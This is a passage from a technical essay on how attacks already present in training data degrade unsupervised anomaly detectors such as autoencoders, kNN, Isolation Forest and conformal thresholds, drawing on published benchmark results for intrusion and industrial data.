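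But normal traffic consists of many groups. In the earlier example, it filled 500 cells with about 20 flows each, while the transfers filled four cells with 50 each. If the cells had nothing in common, the network would learn the transfers first. Different kinds of normal traffic do share some structure, so learning one helps with others, and real traffic falls somewhere between this case and that of a single normal group. The network learns the largest consistent pattern first, which favours normal data only when normal data form that pattern.

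Kim and Kim (2026) prove in *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder with one hidden layer and a fixed decoder goes through a period of training in which every normal point has a lower error than every sufficiently distant anomaly. This period is longer if the normal clusters are compact and similar in size, if anomalies are rare, and if the initial weights already capture the clusters.

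They also ran simulations with 2,000 two-dimensional points, in three normal clusters with anomalies scattered around them. The autoencoder had 32 hidden units for two inputs, so its architecture didn't force it to compress the data. They measured the longest run of epochs (passes through the training data) in which AUROC stayed at 0.9 or above.

- With 3% anomalies, the run lasted 391 epochs. With 25%, it lasted 94.
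- With equal normal clusters, it lasted 596 epochs. When the largest was 27 times the size of the smallest, it lasted 462, because the network can treat a small normal cluster like a group of anomalies.

Scattered anomalies are the favourable case. By the argument above, a tight cluster of the same size would probably end the run sooner.

This suggests stopping training early, after the network has learned normal behaviour but before it has learned the anomalies. However, it is hard to know when to stop. Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on clean and contaminated versions of the same data. AUROC rose steadily and then levelled off on the clean data but fluctuated on the contaminated data, and these fluctuations were not visible in the training loss. In one of their examples, detection performance peaked at iteration 49 of 300.

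The standard rule is to stop training when the error on held-out data no longer falls. As in the tuning of SVDD, copies of the attack in both the training and held-out data make this rule fail, and training goes on for too long.

Huang and colleagues instead monitor the entropy of the losses, which is low when a few points account for most of the total loss, and stop training when it no longer falls. Across 47 data sets, this raised an autoencoder's average AUROC from 0.741 to 0.768. It worked poorly on data sets where many points labelled normal had higher losses than the average anomaly. The company could have the same problem if the network learns the nightly transfers early and the quarterly backup late. The backup's large remaining error will then make the entropy low, and the detector will flag the backup.

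### Sequence autoencoders

For time series, an autoencoder usually reconstructs a window of consecutive time steps instead of a single record. A common design uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the steps in order and carries information from one to the next. According to *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026), researchers generally train these models on windows that slide forward one step at a time. An anomalous time step therefore appears in as many training windows as there are steps in a window, except near the start and end of the recording, where it appears in fewer.

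If 100 steps of a 10,000-step recording are anomalous and occur at random moments, about 26% of 30-step windows contain at least one, although only 1% of the steps are anomalous. If the anomalous steps form one unbroken run in the middle of the recording, they affect 129 windows, or 1.3%.

Each anomalous step appears in 30 overlapping windows, so the network is trained to reproduce it at 30 different positions, mostly surrounded by normal steps. A quarter of the windows treated as normal contain an anomalous step. The overlap doesn't give these steps more weight in the loss, since normal steps also appear in 30 windows each. An unbroken run of anomalous steps affects far fewer windows than isolated ones do, but 71 of those windows consist entirely of anomalous steps. They contain a consistent pattern, which is easier to learn than isolated anomalies.

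*AdaTrendLike* (2026) reports experiments in which between 10% and 50% of the anomalous samples in the test data were moved into the training data. This had little effect where the anomalies were mostly erratic spikes or abrupt changes. On the water-treatment data, however, the model over-generalised. Its estimate of normal variance grew to accommodate the anomalous fluctuations, which made anomalies harder to detect.

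Overlap can't explain every failure of a sequence model. Ozbek and colleagues tested eleven detectors, and their LSTM autoencoder had the best F1 on clean data, 0.88. Its F1 fell to 0.44 when they added attack records amounting to 1% of the normal ones. They put these records in a block at the end of the normal data before cutting windows of 30 steps, so only about 1% of the windows contained any attack records. The network may have had enough capacity to memorise the attack states.

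### Denoising score matching

A newer family of detectors has the same fault, although it doesn't compress the data. These detectors use the "score", which here means the gradient of the log density, ∇ log p(x), and points in the direction where data become denser. In *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection*, Livernoche, Zan and Rabbany (2026) train a network to estimate this score by adding random noise to each training point and having the network predict the step back to the original. The anomaly score is the length of the network's output, called the score norm, which should be large far from the training data and small near them.

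Livernoche and colleagues point out that this training pushes the score towards zero at every training point, including the anomalies. The network therefore learns to give anomalies a small score norm.

In a one-dimensional example, the normal class is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noisy normal data have a variance of 1.25. With clean training data, an attack at x = 10 has a score norm of 10/1.25 = 8, while a normal point at x = 1 has a score norm of 0.8. If the training set contains copies of the attack, nearly all noisy training points around 10 came from those copies, so denoising returns them to 10. The score norm at 10 then drops to about zero, lower than that of a typical normal point.

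The contamination rate hardly affects this result. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) gives the score of a mixture as

∇ log p(x) = w⁺(x) · ∇ log p⁺(x) + w⁻(x) · ∇ log p⁻(x)

where all the densities include the noise, w⁻(x) = ε · p⁻(x)/p(x) is the local share of anomalies around x, and w⁺(x) = 1 − w⁻(x). In the example, w⁻ at x = 10 is practically 1 whether ε is 1% or one in a million, because there is almost no normal data there. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes this as a general limitation: if two groups of points are well separated, score matching can't determine how much of the data each contains. The formula assumes a perfectly trained network, though. A real one may never learn a very rare anomaly.

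More noise can help, because it merges the attack cluster with the normal data. If the noise in the example has a standard deviation of 5 and ε is 1%, the score norm is about 0.36 for the attack and about 0.04 for the normal point at x = 1, so the attack stands out again. But Livernoche and colleagues show that too much noise blurs the fine structure of the data, which makes normal points and anomalies harder to tell apart.

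On 57 benchmark data sets, the basic version of Livernoche and colleagues' detector had a mean AUPRC of 0.584 with clean training data and 0.194 with contaminated data. Contamination may not account for the whole difference, because AUPRC also depends on the share of anomalies in the test set. However, MCD reached 0.321 in the contaminated setting. When a refined version of the detector skipped the most suspicious points during training, its AUPRC in that setting rose from 0.188 to 0.343, which suggests that the contaminants had substantially lowered its performance.

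### Telling contamination from over-generalisation

A reconstruction-based detector can also reproduce anomalies that were never in its training data. PCA perfectly restores every point in its retained subspace, however far the point is from the normal data. If the company's ordinary flows vary mainly in size, an enormous transfer could lie along a retained direction and have a small reconstruction error even if the recording was clean. In simulations reported in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* (2021), a PCA detector trained on 10,000 normal points in 30 dimensions caught fewer anomalies shifted along the main directions of variation than along minor ones.

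Non-linear autoencoders also over-generalise in this way. Bouman and Heskes trained one on clean images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7, with a code of only two numbers. They constructed an image that didn't resemble any of the three digits but had a reconstruction error of 0.014, while the best-reconstructed training image had an error of 8.47. The problem didn't occur with every choice of digits or random starting weights, and in some cases it appeared and disappeared from one epoch to the next.

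A low reconstruction error on an attack could come from contamination or from over-generalisation. To find out which, a researcher can train the same model twice, once on clean data and once on the same data with examples of attack type A added. The researcher then tests both versions on new examples of type A and on examples of type B, which was in neither training set.

| Error on A after clean training | Effect of adding A on the error for A | Effect of adding A on the error for B | Likely explanation |
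|---|---|---|---|
| High | Falls | Little change | The model learned A from the contamination |
| High | Falls | Falls | Contamination made the model accept a wider range of inputs |
| Low | Little change | Little change | The model over-generalises even from clean data |

The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes, so Nkashama and colleagues draw the attacks used to contaminate the training data from a separate pool, and none also appears in the test set. They keep the proportions of normal and attack data in the test set constant and repeat each experiment 20 times with different random splits.

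In *Robustness of ML-Enhanced IDS to Stealthy Adversaries*, Wong and Emanuello (2021) trained an autoencoder on network flows of which 0%, 0.75% or 1.5% were "exploits", attacks that use known software weaknesses. They tested it on other exploits and on "fuzzers", which bombard a program with random input. After clean training, the detector separated both types from normal traffic fairly well. Adding exploits to the training data made it slightly worse at detecting exploits, more so at 1.5% than at 0.75%. Its errors on fuzzers hardly changed at 0.75%, and its detection of them improved at 1.5%, probably by chance.

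This looks most like the first row of the table, but the evidence is weak because the effects were small, each result came from a single run, and reaching 1.5% required removing normal flows from the training set. Wong and Emanuello conclude that their detector is robust to this sort of contamination, though they call the results preliminary.

Removing anomalies from the training data helps only if contamination is why the detector reproduces them. If investigators identify the nightly transfers, the company can delete them from the recording, retrain the detector and check whether the transfers' reconstruction error rises. If it stays low, the detector would have missed the intruder even with a clean recording, and the company needs a different model.

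Bouman and Heskes suggest a way to check for over-generalisation without known anomalies. A user decodes many possible codes and looks for outputs that have low reconstruction error but lie far from all the training data. The check can't reveal that the model has memorised the intruder's transfers, because those transfers are in the training data.

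## What experiments with contaminated training sets have measured

If the reasoning so far is right, near-copies of one attack should severely degrade nearest-neighbour detectors even at very low contamination rates, and detectors that model the data more coarsely should degrade less. Experiments that compare clean with contaminated training broadly confirm the first prediction, but the second holds only on some data sets.

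### Eleven detectors at a water-treatment plant

Ozbek and colleagues used 449,919 records from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, each with 44 readings from sensors and equipment. About 12% of the records come from attacks. For most detectors, they divided the records at random into training (70%), validation (15%) and test sets (15%). This gave about 277,000 normal training records, which they contaminated in three ways:

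- Random injection adds attack records picked at random and treats them as normal.
- Similarity-targeted injection adds the attack records closest to the average normal record.
- Feature noise adds no records, but puts small random errors into some of the normal ones.

They set contamination at 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the number of clean records. With injection, 10% corresponds to ε = 9.1%, because the attack records also increase the total. They ran every combination with three random seeds.

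The experiments covered detectors from the earlier sections and three others. Angle-based outlier detection (ABOD) measures how much the directions from a point to its neighbours vary. The histogram-based outlier score (HBOS) measures how rare a point's value is in each feature separately. The cluster-based local outlier factor (CBLOF) groups the data into clusters and scores each point by the size of its cluster and its distance from a cluster centre.

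| Detector | F1, clean training | Attacks missed, clean training | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| LOF | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| ABOD | 0.874 | 20% | 0.674 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| kNN | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| HBOS | 0.771 | 34% | 0.007 |
| CBLOF | 0.754 | 39% | 0.182 |
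| Isolation Forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |
| MCD | 0.726 | 32% | 0.126 |

Random injection at 1% halved the F1 of four of the five best detectors, to 0.398 for LOF, 0.335 for kNN, 0.305 for ABOD and 0.440 for the LSTM autoencoder. At higher rates, the LSTM autoencoder's F1 barely changed, but the other three fell to about 0.2 in their worst conditions. That made them useless, because 12% of the test records are attacks and flagging every record would give an F1 of 0.22. The ordinary autoencoder declined gradually, reaching 0.566 at 10%.

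Similarity-targeted injection often harmed detection less than random injection at low rates, but LOF, kNN and ABOD failed under it at 10%. The size of the attack pool probably explains why targeted injection needed a higher rate to cause failure. The training portion held about 38,000 attack records. Injection at the 1% rate uses the 7% of them nearest to the average normal record, and these may come from only a few of the attacks. Injection at the 10% rate uses 72% of the pool, which must include most kinds of attack.

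Feature noise had almost no effect, but the noise tested was very weak. Its standard deviation was 15% of each feature's standard deviation, which increases the variance of the altered records by only about 2%, so Ozbek and colleagues limit their conclusion to noise of this size.

### Why four of the detectors hardly changed

Isolation Forest, HBOS, PCA and the one-class SVM never lost more than 0.068 of F1. Ozbek and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' use of more aggregated information, which depends less on any small neighbourhood. But these detectors also started with lower F1 scores. Isolation Forest missed 42% of the attacks even after clean training, and contamination can't reduce detection of attacks that are already missed. The attacks it did catch were presumably the extreme ones, which stay easy to isolate. Its F1 of 0.733 is still far better than LOF's 0.398 at 1% contamination,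 so it is the better choice on this data for a user who doubts that the recording is clean. If the recording is known to be clean, choosing Isolation Forest would lower F1 by 0.14.

The choice of threshold also made the results look better. For every contaminated model, Ozbek and colleagues picked a new threshold that gave a high F1 on clean, labelled validation data. If contamination shifts all the scores but leaves their order intact, this procedure shows no loss, so the figures mostly measure damage to the ranking. The company with the intruder could not reset its threshold this way because it has no labelled attacks.

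The SVM's stability is surprising because its ν was only 0.01. The bound ε/ν allows the attack records to carry up to 99% of the weight at the 1% budget, and it no longer restricts them at 3% or more. So the cap on individual weights can't have protected the SVM. The new threshold probably helped, since it undoes any change in ρ, the level that places the boundary.

The kernel width may also have helped. Ozbek and colleagues used a standard setting that ties the width to the variance of the data, which makes the average similarity between two randomly chosen training records at least e⁻², or about 0.14. Distant records then still influence each other's scores, so the scores of a compact group of attacks also depend on records outside the group, unlike in the earlier example with a narrow kernel. The experiment tested neither explanation directly, because it did not vary the kernel width or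 the way of choosing the threshold.

The random split, in contrast, probably made the neighbour methods look worse. Plant readings change slowly, so consecutive records are nearly identical, and a random split puts records from the same attack into both the training and the test set. LOF, kNN and ABOD used a random subsample of 50,000 training records. If an attack lasts 3,000 records, about 2,100 land in the training portion, the 1% budget injects about 150 of those, and the subsample keeps about 27 if it is drawn after the injection. That is more than enough to hide the attack's test records from kNN (k = 5) and LOF (k = 20).

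Ozbek and colleagues mention the split as a limitation but didn't measure its effect, so it's only an inference that the neighbour methods would lose less if the contaminating attacks and the test attacks came from separate incidents. The random split may be more realistic for the company, though, because its intruder is still active and the attack in the recording is the same one the detector has to catch later.

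The LSTM autoencoder had a different split, which kept the normal data in order and used the second half of the attack period for testing. However, its contaminating records came from the same random 70% of all attack records that the other detectors used. Some of them must therefore date from the test period, and a few may be test records. This could explain part of the autoencoder's steep fall.

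Ozbek and colleagues also tuned the two autoencoders more than most of the other detectors, which ran with default or nearly default settings. They tried 426 configurations of the autoencoder and 216 of the LSTM version, and chose the final ones partly for their F1 under 10% similarity-targeted contamination. The autoencoders' scores fell as much as they did even though this selection favoured robust configurations.

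### Trucks and servers

Isolation Forest and the one-class SVM did much worse in a 2026 benchmark from prognostics, the field of predicting machine failures. In *Robust Anomaly Detection Under Contaminated Data*, Donné, Davis and colleagues compared detectors in both transductive and inductive use.

The transductive experiment left the anomalies in the data at their natural rate. A plain autoencoder had an AUPRC of 0.41 on faults in Scania trucks, 0.46 on a collection of server measurements and 0.77 on simulated wear in ship engines. Isolation Forest had 0.37, 0.42 and 0.57. The autoencoder did better on all three contaminated datasets, but there was no clean run to show how much the contamination lowered either detector's scores.

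The inductive experiment comes closer to measuring how much contamination harms detection. Donné and colleagues trained on part of the truck and server data, tested on a fixed held-out part, and raised the contamination rate in steps, from 1.7% to 46% for the trucks and from 4.5% to 61% for the servers. The table shows the change in AUPRC from its value at the lowest contamination rate.

| Data | ε | Autoencoder | Isolation Forest | One-class SVM |
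|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 6% | −21% | −1% | −12% |
| Trucks | 25% | −30% | −6% | −52% |
| Trucks | 46% | −55% | −14% | −69% |
| Servers | 15% | −24% | −15% | −21% |
| Servers | 28% | −27% | −33% | −38% |
| Servers | 61% | −29% | −50% | −47% |

Robustness to contamination on one data set is weak evidence of robustness on another. Isolation Forest's performance barely changed on the truck data up to 25% contamination, but it lost half its AUPRC on the server data, more than the autoencoder did. The SVM, which was stable on the water plant data, had the largest loss of the three methods on the truck data.

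These results have a serious confound, however, because Donné and colleagues raised the contamination rate by deleting normal records rather than adding anomalies. Going from 1.7% to 46% removes 98% of the normal training data, and going from 4.5% to 61% removes 97%. An autoencoder trained on a fiftieth of the normal data would probably get worse even without anomalies. Isolation Forest needs only 256 points per tree, so it should be less affected by the deletion itself, which may partly explain its flat curve on the trucks. A clean training set cut down to the same sizes would separate the effect of contamination from that of having less normal data, but the benchmark has no such control.

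The design also keeps the number of anomalies constant. A kNN detector would therefore find the same number of near-copies at every contamination rate, and the experiment would miss masking by count almost entirely. (Donné and colleagues didn't include a nearest-neighbour detector.)

### Network intrusions

Earlier studies from the Université de Sherbrooke used the more natural design of adding attacks to a fixed set of normal records. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) tested six deep detectors on three collections of network traffic with up to 12% contamination. In 2024, Nkashama and colleagues added two collections of traffic from internet-connected devices. The table gives the 2024 F1 scores, first with clean training data and then at ε = 12%. DAGMM fits a mixture of Gaussians to an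 autoencoder's output, DSEBM learns an "energy" that should be high for anomalies, and NeuTraL AD learns by comparing transformed versions of each record.

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.938 → 0.699 | 0.942 → 0.813 | 0.602 → 0.234 |
| DAGMM | 0.938 → 0.407 | 0.860 → 0.777 | 0.417 → 0.159 |
| DSEBM | 0.967 → 0.925 | 0.934 → 0.785 | 0.329 → 0.318 |
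| NeuTraL AD | 0.937 → 0.817 | 0.944 → 0.821 | 0.617 → 0.248 |

The newest of the three collections, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, was the hardest even with clean training, and contamination hurt the autoencoder and NeuTraL AD most there. At 12% contamination, only 21% of the autoencoder's alarms were correct. That is about the share of attacks in the test set, so the autoencoder did no better than picking records at random. DSEBM hardly changed, but its F1 with clean training was already about what a detector would get by flagging every record.

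Nkashama and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the attacks overlap with normal traffic. In two-dimensional plots, KDDCUP's two classes are mostly separate, while the infiltration attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 lie among the normal traffic. This explanation is plausible, but the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 plot shows only that one type of attack.

High scores on KDDCUP are also weak evidence of how well a detector would perform when trained on a company's ordinary traffic. According to the 2022 paper, attacks make up 80% of that collection, so the researchers swapped the labels to make the majority class "normal". The detectors therefore learned what attacks look like, and the contamination was ordinary traffic.

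Nkashama and colleagues contaminated the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 training data with one type of attack at a time. They used an autoencoder with an extra penalty on large codes, which had an F1 of 0.63 when trained on clean data. Adding 1% of distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target, reduced F1 to 0.57. Adding 1% of traffic from bots (hijacked machines under an attacker's remote control) reduced it to 0.53, and 1% of ordinary denial-of-service attacks reduced it to 0.50. A 5% mixture of all attack types reduced it to 0.53, so the mixture did less harm than 1% of ordinary denial-of-service attacks. After training with 1% bot traffic, the autoencoder detected none of the bot traffic in the test set.

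This is the closest published result to the company's situation, where one kind of attack is repeated throughout the recording. The overall F1 understates the problem in such a case, because a detector's performance on attacks in general could drop only slightly even if it no longer detects the only attack taking place.

Contamination can also improve detection of some attacks. With the 5% mixture, the autoencoder detected more SQL injections (malicious database commands) and more infiltration attempts, though it still missed most of the latter. It also raised more false alarms on normal traffic, so some of the improvement may come from flagging more records of every kind.

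Wong and Emanuello saw a similar improvement on fuzzers and proposed how contamination might improve detection even of the class it came from. If that class is varied, a small sample may not represent all of it, and the model could fit the sample better but the rest of the class worse. They didn't test this idea, and it would not apply to the company's near-identical transfers.

### Fifty-seven tabular data sets

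The results of Livernoche and colleagues are valuable because they cover 57 data sets, and a single data set can favour one detector by accident. However, their clean and contaminated runs used different test sets. In the clean runs, the detector trained on half of the normal points and scored the other half together with all the anomalies. In the contaminated runs, it scored the whole data set. At the average contamination rate of 11.9%, this difference alone lowers the AUPRC of random scores from about 0.21 to 0.12.

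AUROC doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, so it allows a fairer comparison than AUPRC. The refined score-matching detector's AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.602, not far above chance, so much of its drop in AUPRC came from worse detection. In the contaminated setting, MCD had the highest AUROC of all the methods, 0.730, while kNN had 0.665 and LOF 0.608.

Those contaminated runs also fall between transductive and inductive use. Livernoche and colleagues drew each training set from the full data set with replacement, which on average includes about 63% of the distinct points. Most of the anomalies a detector had to find were therefore in its training data, often more than once. The results apply better to searching data that has already been collected than to monitoring new data.

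On individual data sets, the contamination rate alone was a poor guide to how well a detector performed. On "http", a collection of web traffic with 0.4% attacks, kNN had an AUPRC of 0.021 and MCD had 0.861. On a breast-cancer data set with 35% anomalies, MCD reached 0.960. But MCD did worse than kNN on mammography data with 2.3% anomalies, scoring 0.037 against 0.158.

The http result looks like masking by count. Livernoche and colleagues limited each data set to 50,000 records, and 0.4% of that is still about 200 attacks. The records have only three features, so many of these attacks are probably near-copies. The result is hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that kNN degrades more gracefully than density-based methods at very low contamination. The remark may hold for scattered anomalies, but kNN failed on both the http and water-plant data at contamination rates of 1% or less.

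### What predicts the damage better than the contamination rate

Within a single data set, more contamination of the same kind usually does more harm. *SetAD* (2025) reports that on six data sets, every method's AUPRC fell as contamination rose from 2% to 20%, though some fell more slowly than others. The contamination rate is much less useful for comparing data sets or for predicting how one particular recording will affect a detector.

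The contamination rate ε depends on whether one counts windows or single time steps. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that about 74% of the training windows in one benchmark contain an anomaly, and notes that the share of anomalous time steps can still be low. The same recording can therefore have a much higher ε for a detector that scores windows than for one that scores single steps.

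A better predictor is how closely the anomalies in the training data resemble the ones that come later. *IMPACT* (2026) describes how, at contamination rates of 2% to 10%, detectors increasingly missed test anomalies similar to the contaminating ones. The bot experiment is an extreme example. Most benchmarks take the contaminating and test anomalies from the same pool, so the two are very similar. Their results are therefore pessimistic for a company whose next intruder will differ from the one in its training data, but fair if the same intruder is still present.

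The number of near-copies determines the outcome for nearest-neighbour methods. Overlap between anomalies and normal data probably matters too, since contamination harmed the Sherbrooke autoencoder most where attacks were already hard to tell apart from normal traffic. No study has isolated the effect of this overlap.

Donné and colleagues measured another candidate, the dispersion of the anomalies. They used a ratio called normalised clusteredness:

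NC = (average distance between two normal points) / (average distance between two anomalies)

A high NC means that the anomalies lie close together. As contamination rose, the autoencoder's AUPRC tended to fall more steeply on servers with more dispersed anomalies. It fell quickly on a server with an NC of 0.33 but hardly changed on one with an NC of 0.53. The truck data, where the autoencoder lost more than half its AUPRC, had an NC of about 0.12.

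The correlation between NC and the slope was 0.40 (n = 30, p = 0.03), so dispersion accounts for about 16% of the variation in slope between servers. Donné and colleagues call the correlation too weak for a definitive conclusion. They also describe the collection as covering 28 servers, an unexplained discrepancy that hardly matters, since the same correlation with n = 28 would give p ≈ 0.035. Deleting normal data also affects these slopes.

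Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *RoSAS*, suggest by contrast that scattered anomalies in the unlabelled data may not influence training much. They were discussing an artificial example for a detector that also learns from some labelled anomalies, and they didn't compare training on contaminated data with training on clean data. Still, their remark is consistent with the argument that an autoencoder learns 200 identical transfers more easily than 200 unrelated glitches.

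The two views may be compatible, because Donné and colleagues started from data that already contained 4.5% anomalies. If an autoencoder had learned a tight group of anomalies at that rate, adding more would do little further harm, and its curve would be flat. A flat curve can therefore mean either that the detector is robust or that it had failed from the start.

The servers' anomalies were also not very tightly grouped by this measure. All the NC values were below 1, and even on the server with an NC of 0.53, the anomalies were on average almost twice as far apart as the normal points. The company's file transfers are near-copies, so their NC would be far above 1. NC can also be low even when anomalies form tight groups, because it averages over all pairs. If the anomalies form four compact clusters far from one another, three quarters of the pairs span two clusters, and the anomalies look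 dispersed. To settle the disagreement, an experiment would need to start from clean data and vary how tightly the anomalies cluster, while holding their number and their distance from normal data fixed.

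## How contamination corrupts the alarm threshold

Contamination can make a detector miss attacks even if its ranking is perfect. Suppose the company's detector scores all 200 of the intruder's flows higher than any of the 9,800 ordinary ones, so its AUROC is 1. The team has no labels, so it sets the threshold to flag the top 1% of the recording, expecting false alarms on about 1% of ordinary traffic. The 100 flows above the threshold all belong to the intruder, and so do the next 100 below it. If the intruder's transfers next week get similar scores, about half of them will raise no alarm.

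On a clean recording, the same rule would have put the threshold among the scores of the highest-scoring ordinary flows, and the detector would have caught every transfer. The contamination affects the detection of milder attacks even more. The detector now always misses attacks that score above all ordinary traffic but below all the transfers, though it would have caught them after clean training. A raised threshold can help any attack escape detection, whereas damage to the ranking mostly helps attacks that resemble the contamination.

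The outcome is also worse if the 200 transfers all have the same score. The threshold then equals that score, and the detector would accept them all because scikit-learn treats a point exactly on the threshold as normal.

### The "contamination" setting

If every anomaly scores higher than every normal point, the detector's accuracy depends only on ε, the share of the training set that is anomalous, and q, the share that the threshold flags. When q is below ε, the detector finds a share q/ε of similar anomalies and raises no false alarms. When q is above ε, it finds all of them, with a false positive rate of (q − ε)/(1 − ε). The best choice is therefore q = ε, which is why many libraries call this setting "contamination".

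PyOD's *API CheatSheet*, part of the documentation for a Python library of anomaly detectors, lists the default as 10%. The setting only determines the threshold, so entering 2% doesn't remove 200 flows from the training data or change any scores. The table shows how different guesses would affect the company if next week's 10,000 flows had the same mix and scores as the recording.

| Setting | Attacks caught, of 200 | False alarms | F1 |
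|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 100 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2% | 200 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 200 | 300 | 0.57 |
| 10% | 200 | 800 | 0.33 |

With the default of 10%, four out of five alarms are false. A setting of 1% has a higher F1 score, even though it misses half the attacks. A company that fears intruders more than wasted work might still prefer 10%.

scikit-learn's *IsolationForest* page records that this detector also had a default of 10% until version 0.22. The current default is a fixed threshold, equivalent to 0.5 on the scale used earlier for Isolation Forest scores. Attacks in the recording can't push a fixed threshold up, and the transfers would still exceed it if they scored about 0.69, as in the earlier estimate. But a fixed threshold doesn't correspond to any particular false positive rate, so the team wouldn't know in advance how many ordinary flows it would flag.

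Other detectors set the threshold at a fixed percentile of the training scores. *ContraLog* (2026), which describes a detector for computer logs, uses the 95th. The percentiles that would have given the best F1 on three log collections, calculated using the test labels, were 96.1, 96.7 and 97.9. The paper gives contamination of the training set as one reason why the best threshold varies.

### Estimating ε from the scores

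Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, propose a way to replace the guess with an estimate. Their method has four steps:

1. Run ten different detectors, so that each data point has a list of ten scores.
2. Group the points into clusters with similar lists, assuming that each cluster is either entirely normal or entirely anomalous.
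3. Order the clusters from most to least anomalous, and estimate how likely it is that the top one, the top two and so on are anomalies. A cluster can count as anomalous only if every cluster above it does.
4. Combine these probabilities with the cluster sizes to get a probability distribution for ε.

The user still has to supply two numbers, the probability that the data contain no anomalies and the probability that anomalies make up more than 15%. Both are 1% by default.

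On 22 data sets, the estimate of ε was off by 0.026 on average, compared with 0.033 for the best of 21 alternatives. Using the estimate instead of the true ε reduced F1 by about 12% on average. The F1 comparison included only the detectors that had the best F1 on each data set when given the true ε.

An error of 0.026 would be large for the company, whose true ε is 0.02. An estimate of 0.046 would produce 260 false alarms per 10,000 flows, and an error in the other direction could reduce the estimate to zero, so that no flow raises an alarm. The average error may not apply to a recording with so few anomalies, but Perini and colleagues also found the estimates less accurate on several data sets, including a well-known collection of network intrusions.

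The method's bigger limitation is that it can count only anomalies with high scores. Nearest-neighbour detectors give near-copies low scores. The method averages over all ten detectors to order the clusters, so the transfers could end up in the middle even if Isolation Forest ranks them near the top. Rare legitimate behaviour can also get high scores. If the quarterly backup scores higher than the transfers, the method can't count the transfers as anomalies without counting the backup too.

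Simpler methods place a threshold directly on one detector's scores, for example by looking for a gap or an unusually long tail. The *Benchmarks* section of the documentation for PyThresh, a library of such methods, reports tests with six detectors on 16 data sets. Many of the methods did better than picking ε at random between 1% and 20%, which is a weak baseline. Most overestimated ε and so flagged extra normal points as anomalies.

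A company with many similar networks can use one whose ε is known to estimate ε for another. Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis (2022) describe a way to do this in *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity*, using the shape of the score distributions. The company then doesn't have to label every network, but it still has to establish ε for the first one, and as Patra and Ben Taieb point out, the method assumes that the two are similar. A later section covers estimates that use a trusted normal set.

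### Conformal p-values

Instead of estimating ε, a user can choose an acceptable false positive rate, α. Conformal outlier detection keeps to this rate by comparing each new point's score with those of a reference sample, a set of n normal points that the detector wasn't trained on. The p-value of a new point with score s is

p = (1 + number of reference scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p ≤ α. Suppose the reference sample has 999 flows and nine of them score at least as high as a new flow. The new flow's p-value is then 10/1,000, or 0.01.

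If the new flow is normal and comes from the same distribution as the reference sample, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This limit holds for any detector, although a poor one will catch few attacks.

The reference sample has to be fairly large because, with n reference points, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). An α of 1% needs at least 99 reference points, and checking many flows at once can require far more. *Beyond Validity* (2026) examines this for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Suppose the team checks 1,000 flows, five of them attacks, and wants to keep that share below 10%. For only the five attacks to be flagged, their p-values must be at most 5/1,000 × 0.1 = 0.0005, which requires at least 1,999 reference flows even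 if the detector separates attacks from normal traffic perfectly.

### When the reference sample contains anomalies

A sample of that size is hard to verify by hand. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse what happens if it contains n₀ normal points and n₁ anomalies. Let F be the expected share of those anomalies that score at or below the alarm threshold. They prove that

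false positive rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F)

The false positive rate therefore stays below α as long as F is less than 1 − α. At α = 1%, this means more than 1% of the anomalies in the reference sample must score above the threshold, which is a weak requirement for a working detector.

If the company's reference sample contains 9,800 ordinary flows and 200 top-scoring transfers, about half the transfers score above the threshold. With F ≈ 0.5, the bound is about 0.0001, so ordinary traffic hardly ever raises an alarm. But the detector again misses half of next week's transfers, because α = 1% puts the threshold in the same place as flagging the top 1% did.

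*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) gives a short argument for the same effect. Replacing some normal reference points with higher-scoring anomalies cannot reduce the number of reference scores above a new point's score. Every p-value therefore rises or stays the same, and the detector raises fewer alarms. In the paper's simulation, 5% contamination reduced the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to about 0.9%.

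They describe this as failing safe, which makes sense in particle physics, where a false alarm could mean announcing a particle that doesn't exist. For the company, missing an intruder is usually the worse error, and a drop in alarms would look like an improvement.

If all the anomalies score below the threshold, F is 1 and the bound is α · (1 + n₁/(n₀ + 1)), or 1.02% in the example, so accidental contamination hardly raises the false positive rate. The anomalies can score this low if the detector learned the transfers during training. The main problem is then that the detector ranks the transfers as normal, which no threshold can fix.

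The bound assumes that the normal points in the reference sample are still a random sample of normal behaviour. Replacing the highest-scoring normal points with low-scoring ones breaks this assumption and lowers the threshold. In *LLmFPCA-detect* (2025), replacements that depended on the scores raised the false positive rate, even with a different anomaly score. A correction designed for such replacements prevented the increase in the cases shown, but the detector then caught substantially fewer anomalies.

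### Cleaning the reference sample with a few labels

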